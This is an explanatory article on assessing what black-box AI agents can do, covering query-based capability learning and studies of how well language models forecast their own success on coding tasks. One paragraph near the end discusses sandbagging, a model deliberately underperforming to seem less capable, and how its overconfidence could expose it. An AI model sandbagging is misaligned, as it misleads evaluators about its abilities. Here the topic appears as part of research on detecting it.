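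If the oracle answers only "yes" or "no" to a proposed description, the number of queries needed can grow exponentially. Angluin constructs a family of success rules, with $2n$ conditions and $n+1$ ways of succeeding, for which any method needs at least $2^n-1$ queries in the worst case. With twenty conditions and eleven ways of succeeding, that is 1,023 queries instead of 232, and every two further conditions roughly double the number. A robot that says "no, that description is wrong" helps much less than one that adds "I can also manage with the lift out of order if the load is light".

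The wording of a question can prevent useless counterexamples. Take again the robot with a single working combination, and suppose the evaluator may only propose single situations. If she asks an equivalence query, "is this exactly where you succeed?", the robot can truthfully say "no" and offer the proposed situation itself as the counterexample, since it fails there. That rules out only one combination, so finding the right one may take 1,048,575 queries. If she asks a superset query, "is this the *only* place where you could succeed?", a truthful "no" has to come with a situation in which the robot does succeed. That situation is the working combination, so she needs only one or two queries.

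Suppose she replaces equivalence queries with random tests for the same robot, as Angluin proposes for experts who can't judge a whole rule. The robot will almost certainly fail in all of a few hundred random situations, so the description "it never succeeds" will pass. That description is wrong in only one situation out of a million, so it does very well by the usual standard of average accuracy, but it is useless to anyone who wants to know how to get a delivery.

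Some families of sets are hard to identify even with all six types of query. The last construction in Angluin's paper has $N$ candidates and needs $N-1$ queries in the worst case, because the oracle can always choose a reply that rules out at most one candidate. Hayashi, Matsumoto and colleagues later found a general criterion for each combination of the six types. A learner can identify a set with a manageable number of queries exactly when every group of remaining candidates has a query that eliminates a fair share of the group whatever the answer. An evaluator can apply this test informally to her own questions. A question is a poor one, however general it sounds, if its most likely answer would leave almost every possibility open.

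### Plan outcome and action precondition queries

Query learning assumes that the oracle can answer without any work, but a robot has to do work to answer. Verma and Srivastava compare two classes of query by how much work they create for both the questioner and the robot. They use STRIPS notation, in which an action's preconditions form a plain conjunction.

The question about loading the same package twice was a *plan outcome query*. It consists of a starting state $s_I$ and a plan $\pi$, and the answer is the pair

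$$\langle \ell,\; s_\ell \rangle,$$

where $\ell$ is the number of completed steps and $s_\ell$ is the final state. In one of their examples, a truck is at location 1 and the plan is to drive from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3, and then from 2 to 1. The agent completes two steps and ends with the truck at location 3. It can't carry out the last step because the truck is no longer at location 2, but nothing in the answer gives that reason.

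An *action precondition query* has the same input and a different answer,

$$\langle \ell,\; p_F \rangle,$$

where $p_F$ is the set of preconditions of the action that failed. For the truck, the answer is that the agent completes two steps and that the third requires the truck to be at location 2. To keep the format the same when nothing goes wrong, Verma and Srivastava introduce a dummy action whose precondition never holds, so that every plan ends in a failure of some kind.

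In their informal description, the agent names one precondition that did not hold, but in their formal definition it returns all the preconditions of the failed action. Their count of queries relies on the formal definition. If the agent named only one precondition, the evaluator would have to correct that condition and ask again, possibly once for every precondition.

With plan outcome queries, she has to work out the reasons for failure herself. For each action and each predicate (a statement such as "the truck is at the starting location"), she must determine whether the action requires it to be true, requires it to be false or has no requirement about it, and whether the action changes it. An interrogation algorithm can choose the plans for her, but the work still grows in proportion to the number of predicates times the number of actions. This is $O(|\mathbb{P}^*|\times|\mathbb{A}|)$,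 where $\mathbb{P}^*$ is the set of predicates filled in with the objects an action involves and $\mathbb{A}$ is the set of actions.

Two action precondition queries per action are supposed to be enough. The evaluator first asks about a state in which the action is certain to fail, and the answer lists the action's preconditions. She then asks about a state in which all the preconditions hold and learns the action's effects. The total number of queries is therefore $O(|\mathbb{A}|)$, regardless of the number of predicates.

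Verma and Srivastava ran their algorithm on standard planning problems, using only plan outcome queries. The last column below shows how many queries there would be at two per action.

| Planning problem | Predicates | Actions | Plan outcome queries used | Two per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper | 5 | 3 | 17 | 6 |
| Logistics | 18 | 6 | 68 | 12 |
| Rovers | 82 | 9 | 370 | 18 |
| Freecell | 100 | 10 | 535 | 20 |

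Two queries per action is slightly too few. The formal answer to an action precondition query doesn't include the final state, so the evaluator needs a plan outcome query, or the informal version of the answer, to see the effects. One successful run also may not show every effect. For example, if a truck's headlights are already on, she can't tell whether driving switches them on. A third query would settle this if it reversed the headlights and everything else that isn't a precondition. Three queries per action would still be far fewer than the 535 for Freecell.

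### What the agent has to do to answer

An agent connected to a simulator answers a plan outcome query by carrying out the plan and stopping at the first failure. If no plan is longer than $L$ steps, the agent executes at most $L$ actions per query.

An action precondition query is much harder than a plan outcome query for an agent that has a simulator but no model of its own actions. The simulator shows whether an action works in a particular state, but not why. A condition is a precondition if the action fails in *every* state where the condition does not hold, so Verma and Srivastava conclude that the agent will execute the action in all possible states. With twenty conditions and one simulated action per second, a three-step plan outcome query takes three seconds and an action precondition query takes twelve days.

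This difference disappears in their formal analysis because they assume that the agent stores a table of every transition it can make, with a row for each state and action that records the next state and whether the action succeeded. Both kinds of query then become database queries in first-order logic, the logic of "for all" and "there exists". There are three ways to measure the difficulty of such a query. Data complexity is how the work grows with the size of the table for a fixed question, expression complexity is how it grows with the length of the question for a fixed table, and combined complexity is how it grows when both can vary.

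| Query | Data | Expression | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan outcome, with new variables for each step | AC⁰ | PSPACE | PSPACE |
| Plan outcome, reusing six variables | AC⁰ | ALOGTIME | PTIME |
| Action precondition, with two variables | AC⁰ | ALOGTIME | PTIME |

PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if they take exponential time. PTIME contains those it can solve in a polynomial number of steps. AC⁰ and ALOGTIME are smaller classes of problems that many processors working in parallel can solve very quickly. The entries are upper bounds, and they are the same for both kinds of query once plan outcome queries reuse their variables.

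The formula that Verma and Srivastava print for action precondition queries contains a mistake. It requires the action to succeed in every state where the condition holds and to fail in every state where it doesn't, so a condition passes only if it is the action's sole precondition. Deleting the success requirement corrects the formula and leaves it within the same complexity classes.

The storage assumption matters far more. Verma and Srivastava acknowledge that it almost never holds for the simulator agents people generally encounter. The table has a row for every situation, so a search that takes polynomial time in the size of the table takes exponential time in the number of conditions. Filling in the table also amounts to exhaustive testing.

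If the agent knew that its preconditions formed a conjunction, it could start from one success, change each condition in turn and have the answer after only twenty more runs. But this would move work from the evaluator to the agent. She would ask fewer questions, while the simulator would run about as often as before. The number of queries is therefore a fair measure of effort only within one query class. To compare classes, an evaluator should count the simulator runs or computing time used by both herself and the agent.

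In general, an answer that is easier to use can be harder to produce. Verma and Srivastava describe a choice between an assessment program that can interpret poor answers, and so requires little of the systems it assesses, and a simpler program that requires those systems to explain their failures. They chose the first because they did not want assessment to hold up the development of AI systems by adding complicated requirements. Their program needs only a list of the agent's actions, a simulator and the user's own vocabulary. Someone who controls how a robot is built might reasonably choose the simpler program, since the robot's designers can give it a model of its own actions once and every customer can then question it.

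A robot that plans with an explicit list of preconditions can answer an action precondition query by looking it up, which makes the answer a self-report. A robot that learned its behaviour by trial and error may have no such list. Verma and colleagues likewise note that asking an agent, proposition by proposition, what its actions require and change does not work for simulator-based agents that don't know these things. The second robot can still show what happens in a given situation, so an evaluator can always use plan outcome queries. But without a model of its own actions, it may be unable to answer the questions that would save the evaluator the most work.

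## Building a description of capabilities from the answers

Any agent connected to a simulator can answer plan outcome queries, but each answer covers only one plan. The *agent interrogation algorithm*, which Verma and colleagues introduced in 2021, chooses these queries one after another and builds a capability model from the answers.

The algorithm needs a simulator and information from both the agent and the user. The agent supplies the names of its actions and the objects each one involves, as in load_truck(package, truck, location). The user supplies a vocabulary of predicates, each with a definition that lets a program check whether it is true in a given simulator state. The algorithm translates between the predicates and the simulator's states, so the agent doesn't need to learn the user's vocabulary. In the experiments, the algorithm also had up to 60 starting states, which it collected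 by letting the agent wander at random.

### Why listing the possible models fails

Before an action, a predicate can be required to be true, required to be false, or irrelevant. The action can then make it true, make it false, or leave it unchanged. That gives nine combinations for each action and predicate, but two are redundant, which leaves seven. If a predicate must already be true, making it true changes nothing, and the same goes for false.

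A small agent might have two actions and five propositions, which are predicates applied to particular objects. It has ten pairs of an action and a proposition, so the number of possible models is

$$7^{2\times 5} = 282{,}475{,}249.$$

A program that checked a thousand models a second would take just over three days to check them all, or 150 years if there were a third action.

The algorithm avoids the list by treating the model as a form with blanks. Each of the ten pairs has one blank for the precondition and one for the effect, so this agent's form has twenty, which the algorithm fills in one at a time. A partly completed form stands for every full model that could be made from it, so discarding the form discards them all. For example, ruling out the entry "the first action requires the first proposition" eliminates 2 × 7⁹ models, or about 81 million.

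### Filling in the truck's form

The paper's example is loading a package into a truck, which works only when both are at the same location. Suppose the algorithm has recorded that the truck must be at the location and that loading puts the package in the truck. The next blank is whether the package's presence at the location is "required", "forbidden" or "irrelevant".

To choose between "forbidden" and "irrelevant", the algorithm starts the truck and the package in the same place and has the agent try to load the package. The agent succeeds, so the algorithm discards "forbidden" and every more detailed model that includes it.

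To choose between "required" and "irrelevant", it starts the package somewhere else. The "required" candidate predicts that loading will fail, and the "irrelevant" candidate predicts that it will work. Loading the same package twice would not help yet, because neither candidate includes the package's removal from the location, so both predict that the second load will succeed.

The agent fails to load the distant package. This seems to refute "irrelevant", but the agent might have failed because loading also requires something that the form does not cover yet, such as an open tailgate. The algorithm therefore discards candidates only after the agent completes a plan. After a failure, it searches its collection for a state that includes the same facts and in which the agent can carry out the failed action. It then compares the two states to work out the action's preconditions.

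The paper's printed rule for this last step is wrong. It starts from the state in which the action failed, adds a fact, and records the fact as irrelevant if the action now succeeds. In the truck example, adding the package's presence makes loading possible, so the rule would mark the package's location as irrelevant even though its absence caused the failure. A method that works is to start from a success and change one fact at a time, as the evaluator with twenty conditions did in the previous section. The program recovered the correct models in the experiments, so it presumably does something similar.

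### Getting the question from a planner

The way to test whether a package has to be near the truck is obvious. For less familiar actions, the algorithm gets its question from a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading to a goal.

It sets up an artificial planning problem with two copies of the world, one for each candidate. The planner may use an action if at least one candidate permits it. If both do, the action changes each copy as the corresponding candidate predicts. If only one does, the action switches on a marker, $p_\psi$. The goal is

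$$\exists p\;\bigl[(p^{i}\wedge\neg p^{j})\vee(\neg p^{i}\wedge p^{j})\bigr]\;\vee\; p_\psi,$$

where $p^i$ and $p^j$ are the two copies of a predicate. In words, some predicate is true in one copy and false in the other, or an action was possible in only one of them. Any plan that reaches this goal is a question to which the two candidates give different answers. Verma and colleagues prove that the planning problem has a solution exactly when such a question exists.

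This step saves tests because the planner works only with the candidates, so the agent doesn't have to run until the algorithm has a plan that separates them. The plans are also short. None was longer than three actions in the experiments that compared the algorithm with a rival program. If no plan can separate two candidates, they make the same predictions about everything the evaluator can ask, and the algorithm keeps both.

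### What the guarantee assumes

The theorem guarantees that the algorithm always ends with models equivalent to the agent's own, provided that certain conditions hold. Each action's preconditions must form a plain conjunction, and its effects must be the same every time. The user's vocabulary must be able to express both the preconditions and the effects. The algorithm must also have access to the complete state, in that vocabulary, after each plan.

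The proof sketch also assumes that the algorithm can find, for each action, a state in which it works. The algorithm has no special method for cases like the combination lock, where an action works in only one of 1,048,576 combinations. Sixty states drawn at random would include the right one about once in 17,000 attempts.

### Results, and a comparison with learning from records

Verma and colleagues tested the algorithm on ten agents, each with a hidden model from the International Planning Competition. It recovered the correct model each time, using 17 queries for Gripper and 535 for Freecell. Gripper's form has 30 blanks and Freecell's has 2,000, so Freecell took about one query for every four blanks. A single run can fill in several blanks because its final state shows all of an action's effects at once. The average time per query was under 25 milliseconds, except in Freecell, where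 it was 2.24 seconds.

Two more agents reported the state of a puzzle game as an image. The researchers wrote image classifiers to detect each predicate, and the algorithm again found the correct models, with an average of 201 queries for Sokoban and 252 for Doors. The paper says the experiments never needed as many queries as there were blanks, but its own figures list only 40 blanks for Doors. All twelve agents ran on models written in the planning notation, so the assumption about the form of the model was guaranteed to hold.

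FAMA, a program that Aineto, Celorrio and Onaindia published in 2019, instead learns from records of what an agent happened to do. Verma and colleagues gave it random three-step records, the same length as their own longest plans. FAMA sometimes reached a nearly accurate model sooner, but its accuracy kept rising and falling as more records came in, so an evaluator would not know when to stop adding them. If a fact happened to hold in all the records, FAMA could wrongly include it as a requirement. It also ran out of memory on the Freecell and Barman problems, and could not learn the correct model for Termes, in which some actions require a predicate to be false.

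Random records put FAMA at a disadvantage, because an expert could have picked more informative ones. However, the interrogation algorithm automates that selection.

### Finding capabilities that nobody has listed

The 2021 algorithm describes only the actions on the agent's list. In a video game these are keystrokes, and a user who has a model of what each key does still knows little about whether the agent can win. In their 2022 paper, Verma and colleagues had the program discover the capabilities itself. Their main example is a game like *The Legend of Zelda*, in which the hero must defeat a monster, pick up a key and leave through a door.

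The program gives the agent random tasks and records the states it passes through. It translates these states into the user's vocabulary, where many look alike because the vocabulary leaves out details such as which way the hero is facing. After merging the repeats, the program treats each remaining change as a possible capability. For example, the monster is alive and beside the hero in one state and dead in the next. Replacing the particular monster and squares with placeholders gives a general capability, "defeat the monster". The program uses the interrogation algorithm to complete the capability's preconditions and effects, turning each query into a series of states for the agent to reach.

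Besides determinism and full visibility, the method needs *local connectivity*. Whenever two detailed states look the same in the user's vocabulary, the agent must be able to get from either one to the other. Leaving out the hero's direction does no harm, because he can turn round. But if a delivery robot has no charger, leaving out its battery level is a problem, because the robot cannot get from an empty battery back to a full one. A customer could then read that the robot delivers to any address on her street, check that every listed precondition holds, and still not receive her groceries.

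Verma and colleagues tried the method on four games with two kinds of agent. Agents that followed a hand-written policy nearly always needed more queries than agents that searched for a route, because their policies often did not pass through the states in the query. A "no" from such an agent means that it won't bring about the change, though the game may allow it. This is the right thing to measure for a user who has to rely on that agent. But the program can describe only capabilities that appear in its records. The proof that it finds all of them applies in the limit of infinitely many records and doesn't establish how many are enough.

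The user study from the first section was part of this work. After exclusions, 41 participants had descriptions of the keystrokes and 43 had descriptions of six discovered capabilities. For each of five questions, participants saw two pictures of the game and had to say how to get from one to the other. The group with capability descriptions was faster on all five, and each difference was statistically significant. This is good evidence that capabilities are a better unit of description than keystrokes, but weaker evidence for the method as an alternative to testing, because no group had watched the agent play.

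### Reassessing an agent after an update

A capability model can go out of date when the agent learns or its developer changes the software. Most of the old entries may still be right, so an evaluator may not need to repeat the whole interrogation. *Differential Assessment of Black-Box AI Agents* (Nayyar, Verma and Srivastava, 2022) describes a method that uses the old model and a short record of the agent's current behaviour to decide which entries to ask about.

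Gains are easier to detect than losses. If the agent carries out an action in a state that doesn't meet the old model's preconditions, at least one of those preconditions no longer applies. A lost ability leaves no such sign in the record, because an agent doesn't usually attempt what it can no longer do. In the paper's example, a planetary rover could once collect rock samples with its battery half charged, but after an update it needs a full battery. Every successful collection recorded after the update still fits the old model.

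Nayyar and colleagues detect lost abilities by putting the agent in a mode where it always takes the shortest plan, then comparing that plan with the shortest one under the old model. If the rover first drives to a charger, although it could collect the sample immediately under the old model, it has probably lost an ability. The program then marks the model's entries for the first action that differs and queries the agent only about those entries.

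The new algorithm was tested on six planning problems, with a single record of ten actions for each. When half the entries had changed, it used an average of 6.5 queries for Gripper and 61 for Rovers, while the original algorithm needed 15 and 316 to reach the same accuracy. However, the original algorithm eventually produces a completely correct model, and the new one may not. The new algorithm got at least half the entries right in all six problems even when every entry had changed, and it was nearly accurate for Gripper and Blocksworld with up to 40% changed.

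The errors come from changes that do not show up in the record. The program leaves those entries as they were, so an outdated claim looks the same as one it has just confirmed. The method is useful for routine checks after small updates, but an evaluator should question the agent directly about any entry that safety depends on, whether or not the program has marked it.

### Actions with uncertain results

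A delivery robot may succeed one day and fail the next in what appears to be the same situation. Verma, Karia and Srivastava extend the query approach to such systems in *Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings* (2023). Their models list several possible effects for each capability, with a probability for each. They report that their method needs fewer samples, is more accurate, and learns models in small environments that carry over better to larger ones. They also identify conditions under which the learning is guaranteed to converge.

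When outcomes depend partly on chance, one failure doesn't refute a candidate description that gives success a 90% probability, so the evaluator has to repeat the same query and count the successes. A single success is still enough to refute a description under which success is impossible.

### Agents built on language models

*Discovering and Learning Probabilistic Models of Black-Box AI Capabilities* (Bramblett, Karia and colleagues, 2025) drops more of the assumptions. Its method allows uncertain results and any combination of conditions, such as "a lift or a ramp". It also treats the agent as accepting an aim, such as "make this location clean", and trying to achieve it in its own way. This covers agents that use a language model to choose their actions.

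The program starts with a random walk through the simulator and turns each change it observes into an aim for the agent. For every attempt, it records the starting state, the aim and the final state, all in the user's vocabulary. It groups starting states from which it has observed the same set of results. It then builds two models, which differ only in how they treat states it has not tried.

Suppose the vocabulary covers only whether the day is hot and whether the bag is insulated. The robot has delivered cold yoghurt on a cool day and warm yoghurt on a hot day, both times in an ordinary bag. The *pessimistic* model applies each result only to the states where it occurred, so it makes no prediction about insulated bags. The *optimistic* model applies each result to every state except those that belong to another group, so it allows yoghurt in an insulated bag to arrive either cold or warm.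 The two models therefore differ about insulated bags, so the program should test those next.

Reaching such a state may take several steps, since the robot might first have to fetch the bag. The program looks for a good sequence with *Monte Carlo tree search*, a method known from game-playing programs. Each branch of the tree adds one more aim for the agent to attempt. At each node, the exact version of the program keeps two probability distributions over states, one predicted by each model, and the reward is the distance between them. To decide which aim $c$ to explore from a node $s$, the search picks the one with the highest value of

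$$Q(s,c)+\kappa\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,c)}}.$$

Here $Q(s,c)$ estimates how far apart the predictions will get, $N(s)$ is the number of visits to node $s$, $N(s,c)$ is the number of times the search has tried aim $c$ at that node, and $\kappa$ is a constant. The first term favours sequences that already look informative, and the second favours those the search has tried less often. After 1,000 rounds of search, the program has the agent carry out the resulting policy 25 times.

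A second version of the program saves computation by following individual sampled states instead of whole distributions. It samples only states that both models allow. If the agent reaches a state that only one model allows, the evaluator can discard the other model, so the program doesn't need to search further from that state.

Each new result rules out every model under which it was impossible. The program recomputes only the pessimistic and optimistic models, without listing all the remaining ones. Every model that allows all the observed results lies between these two. They match the agent's true model if they become identical, the program has seen every possible result of every attempt, and the vocabulary can express the true model. The estimated probabilities approach the true ones as the number of runs grows.

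The guarantee has a major drawback, because the pessimistic model's rules always exclude a state that the agent has not tried, while the optimistic model's rules always include it. The two models can become identical only after the agent has attempted every aim in every reachable state that the user's vocabulary distinguishes, which amounts to exhaustive testing at that level of detail. With twenty yes-or-no predicates, that could mean 1,048,576 starting states for each aim. The 2021 algorithm could skip nearly all of them because it assumed that preconditions were plain conjunctions. Bramblett and colleagues dropped that assumption, so their method cannot skip states in this way.

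### What the program found

In practice the program stops long before that point, but its partial models can still be informative. One agent used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini to move around a small grid with locked doors, a key and lava. When told to go to the north-west quarter, it got there 10% of the time, and as a side effect it picked up a key and opened a door that it didn't need. It fetched the blue key from the south-west quarter in 80% of attempts when it started in the north-west, but failed when it started near the key.

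Another agent, a simulated robot with an arm, used Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to choose its moves. It put a green block on a yellow one about 6% of the time, and in 40% of attempts it picked up the whole tower. When the two blocks were close together, its object detector often mistook the yellow block for the green one. These percentages describe small models from 2024 and 2025 and don't show what newer agents can do. But a user would want to know about such faults in any agent, and few people would think to test whether a robot has more trouble fetching a key when the key is already nearby.

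Bramblett and colleagues measured accuracy by comparing each learned model's predictions with the agent's behaviour in a thousand further episodes. Compared with choosing aims at random, the sampling version reduced the average error by about 60% on the grid and 20% for the robot arm. On Blocksworld, a block-stacking problem, random choice needed 19 times as many attempts to reach the same error. The smaller gain for the arm makes sense because its agent behaves so erratically that it often fails to reach the states the program selects for testing.

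These scores have two limitations. Before computing them, the researchers removed rules under which the agent did not achieve its aim, so the scores do not measure how well the models predict outright failure. They also compared the scores only with random choice, which a test suite designed by someone who knew the task might also beat. Rare results are also easy to miss. If a result occurs in 1% of attempts, there is a 78% chance that it will not appear in 25 runs.

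### Is this an alternative to testing?

Wherever the researchers describe how the agents answered in their experiments, the answers came from running the agent in a simulator. A set of queries is therefore a set of well-chosen tests, and the simulator's errors carry over into the model built from the answers. Verma and colleagues (2021) suggest handling this problem separately, by formally verifying simulators. Verification can show that a simulator matches its specification, but not that the specification includes everything that matters on the street. The customer would still have to find out from real deliveries how fast yoghurt warms up in traffic.

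Verma and colleagues argue that the method produces a general description in the user's own words, which a set of test results does not. They add that a developer can provide a simulator for assessment and keep the software private. The argument is convincing for agents like the one in the Logistics problem. If its eighteen predicates could vary independently, they would have 262,144 combinations, and 68 queries produced a model that covers all of them. The model also covers every package and truck, because its entries use placeholders instead of particular objects.

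But the general part of that description comes from the assumed form of the model as well as from the tests. If the assumption is wrong, a readable description can be false in untested situations, as with the robot that needed either a lift or a ramp. Bramblett and colleagues found that general descriptions did not fit their language-model agents well. An earlier version of their program replaced particular objects with placeholders, and the resulting models predicted poorly. The grid agent could pick up the key from some quarters but not others, even though all were connected in the same way. An accurate description of such an agent is more like an organised list of test results than a set of rules.

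Missing predicates cause a different kind of error. If the customer's predicates do not include temperature, the robot will sometimes succeed and sometimes fail in situations that look identical to her. The 2021 algorithm then has no correct model to find. The later methods can record a probability, but it may be misleading, since "delivers cold yoghurt 75% of the time" could describe a robot that always succeeds except in summer. The grid agent's 80% may hide a similar pattern, because the vocabulary gave its position only by quarter. More predicates would help, but the customer has to think of them first, and each one can double the number of states.

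Hidden state inside the agent has the same effect. A language-model agent may act on something it read twenty steps earlier that isn't in a description of its surroundings. Two runs from the same visible state can then differ, and the program will treat the difference as chance.

The simulator must also let the evaluator start over. Bramblett and colleagues require one that can return to any state it has visited before, which is easy for a grid but impossible for a real kitchen. Testing an agent that sends emails or changes customer accounts requires a convincing copy of the email and account systems that the evaluator can reset after every run.

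Open-ended language tasks are the hardest to fit into this scheme. No short program can check whether a summary of a contract is accurate or a letter of condolence is tactful, the way one can check whether a block is on a table. These tasks also have no fixed list of aims. Bramblett and colleagues have a finite list because they build every aim from a fixed set of objects and predicates, and their experiments used only aims consisting of a single fact, such as the robot being in a certain place. For a request like "find out why our sales fell in March", an evaluator has no list of preconditions to fill in and often no simulator, but can still ask the model how likely it is to succeed.

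## How well language models forecast their own success

A model will estimate its chance of success on almost any request, but the estimate is useful only if it tracks how the model performs. Programming is a good area in which to check this because automatic tests can mark a finished program right or wrong.

### Forecasts on short programming tasks

Barkan and colleagues used the 1,140 Python tasks in BigCodeBench, a public benchmark. They showed each model a task, told it not to solve it yet, and asked only for its chance of success as a percentage. They warned the model that failing later would have serious consequences, but did not tell it to avoid overconfidence. The models came from Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families. They included 2024 models such as Claude Sonnet 3.5, and the newest were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from late 2025.

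Every model predicted that it would solve more tasks than it did. Most were still better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from the ones they would fail, as measured by AUROC. Newer and larger Llama and GPT models were no better at this than older and smaller ones. Among the Claude models, overconfidence fell steadily as general capability rose, and AUROC seemed to improve too, but most of the Claude models had a lower AUROC than several of the Llama and GPT models.

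The improvement in the Claude models' AUROC is better evidence of self-knowledge than the drop in their overconfidence, though it is the less clear trend. Overconfidence can fall without a model learning anything about itself. A model that always predicts a 75% chance of success becomes less overconfident just by solving more tasks, while its AUROC stays at 0.5.

The study did not test human programmers for comparison. Barkan and colleagues cite an experiment by Cash and colleagues on trivia and hand-drawn pictures, in which language models separated their right answers from their wrong ones about as well as people did, or better. The AUROC values in that experiment were similar to those on the coding tasks.

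### When a wrong forecast costs money

In a second experiment, the models had to act on their forecasts. Each model played a software contractor and received nine contract offers in a row, each for one BigCodeBench task. For each one, it estimated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. An accepted contract paid $1 if the program passed all its tests and cost $1 if it didn't. Earlier contracts and their results stayed in the conversation, so the model could learn from them.

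The researchers built the offers from 271 tasks that every tested model had solved and 193 that every one had failed. Nine contracts can come in 2⁹ = 512 different patterns of solvable and unsolvable tasks, and each model went through all 512. (GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out later and received a slightly altered set.) At every point in the sequence, half of the offers were therefore within the model's ability. If a model accepts a share $a$ of the solvable contracts and a share $b$ of the unsolvable ones, it earns an average of

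$$\frac{a}{2}-\frac{b}{2}=\frac{a-b}{2}$$

dollars per contract. Accepting everything earns nothing, and so does declining everything. A model that could predict its results perfectly would earn 50 cents.

GPT-4.1 hardly changed its average forecast over the nine contracts, and its profit stayed close to zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became more selective. By the fifth contract it was accepting about half of the offers, the ideal rate, and its profit rose. Profits also rose a lot for the other Claude Sonnet models and for GPT-4.5, while Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. All the models were still overconfident at the ninth contract, with average forecasts above 50%, although they had been told in the prompt that accepting a contract and failing was a sign of overconfidence.

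The profitable models had mostly become more cautious, without becoming much better at recognizing which tasks they could do. Claude Sonnet 3.5's AUROC did not improve at all. The formula shows how profit can rise anyway. Suppose a model accepts every contract at first and later accepts only those it gives at least a 90% chance of success. If 65% of the solvable contracts and 35% of the unsolvable ones meet that threshold, its profit rises from zero to 15 cents per contract, even though its forecasts have not changed.

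The choice of tasks limits what the experiment can show about self-knowledge. The experiment left out the 676 tasks that some models solved and others failed, where a model would need to know about its own abilities to predict its success. On the remaining tasks, a model could predict well by knowing which tasks are hard for language models in general.

Barkan and colleagues also asked whether the decisions made sense given the forecasts. For each amount of money a model might have earned so far, they looked for a threshold such that the model accepted contracts with forecasts above it and declined the rest. Nearly all the decisions fitted such a threshold. At the threshold $p_T$, a rational agent with earnings $w$ is indifferent between accepting and declining, so

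$$p_T\,u(w+1)+(1-p_T)\,u(w-1)=u(w),$$

where $u$ is the value the agent places on its earnings. Setting $u(0)=0$ and $u(1)=1$ gives $u(-1)=-p_T/(1-p_T)$. A model that starts with nothing and wants at least a 75% chance before it accepts is therefore treating the loss of a dollar as three times as bad as the gain of a dollar is good. All the models turned out to be averse to risk in this sense. Their decisions were approximately rational given what they had forecast, but they were still not the best available, because the forecasts were too high.

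This is a fairly weak test of rationality. The researchers fitted the thresholds to the same decisions they were explaining, and a model that accepts almost every contract will fit a low threshold whatever its forecasts are. The model also gave its forecast and its decision in the same line of text, so it may have made the decision agree with the forecast. Still, the result is encouraging for the use of self-forecasts, because it suggests that correcting a model's forecasts would also improve its choices.

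Overconfidence can make it easier to detect *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately scores below its ability to seem less capable. To hit a target score, the model needs an accurate estimate of how many tasks it would otherwise solve. Suppose a model predicts that it can solve 90 tasks out of 100 and targets a score of 50. It will deliberately fail 40 of the 90 and attempt the other 50. If it can really solve only 60 of the 90, it will score about 33. Barkan and colleagues expect that current models would miss their targets by enough for an evaluator to notice.

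Some researchers study decisions instead of asking for a percentage. Psychologists do this with animals, for example by letting an animal skip a trial when it is unsure. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) adapts the approach to language models and reports that leading models introduced since early 2024 show increasingly strong evidence of being able to assess and use their own confidence on factual and reasoning questions. This trend is more favourable than the one in the coding forecasts, but the two findings are compatible because the tasks differ and a model may use information in its choices that it doesn't express well as a number.

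### Before and after a longer task

People now give coding agents much larger jobs than short Python tasks, and an agent may run for many minutes and change several files. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, February 2026) tested three leading models of the time, GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, on 100 tasks chosen at random from SWE-bench Pro, where a typical solution changes 107 lines across four files.

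The forecasts came from a second agent running on the same model as the agent that did the work. Before the work, the second agent could read the code and its history but couldn't run or change anything. After the work, it saw the finished changes and estimated whether they were correct. In a variant, it was told to look for bugs before giving its estimate. Only the estimates made before the work are self-forecasts in the strict sense, because the later ones review a finished attempt.

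| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average forecast before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

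Before attempting the tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 forecast about twice as many successes as they achieved, and Gemini 3 Pro forecast more than four times as many. Gemini's forecasts averaged 99%, so they could differ very little between tasks. Across all the models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were at least 70%, but only 11% of the estimates for successful tasks were below 30%.

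The Brier scores show that these forecasts are of little use when taken at face value. The three models scored 0.33, 0.77 and 0.34 before the work, and the best result for any model with any of the three methods was Claude's 0.26 after looking for bugs. The customer would have done slightly better by assuming a 50% chance of success on every task, which scores 0.25.

The models may still have ranked the tasks usefully, but 100 tasks are too few to be sure. For estimates made before the work, the 95% confidence interval for the AUROC is 0.50 to 0.75 for GPT and 0.49 to 0.78 for Claude, so the true values could be anywhere from no better than guessing to fairly good. For estimates made after the work, the intervals are 0.46 to 0.70 for GPT and 0.42 to 0.67 for Claude.

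All three models had a higher AUROC when estimating success before the work than after it, although they had less information beforehand. None of the differences is statistically significant on its own. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is. In one case, an agent had to add a new dark-mode setting to a web browser. Beforehand, the forecasting agent gave it a 45% chance of success and named the main risk, that the agent might not know the exact name of an option in the underlying software. After seeing the finished code, the reviewing agent raised the estimate to 82% because the logic seemed sound, but the code failed its tests.

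Comparing several models' predictions would not have exposed the problem. Before starting work, all three made the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of these shared predictions were right. In a smaller comparison on 25 tasks, GPT and Gemini both gave GPT's solutions higher marks than Gemini's, so the models do not seem to be simply favoring their own work.

### Asking for bugs first

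Telling the reviewer to look for bugs lowered the estimates of all three models. In one example, an agent had to make a library catalogue return an additional book identifier. The ordinary reviewer judged the one-line change sensible and gave it an 85% chance of being correct. The reviewer looking for bugs found that a later step would still leave the identifier out, and put the chance at 25%. The change was wrong. Across all tasks, the expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. The more careful review cost 52 cents per task instead of 23.

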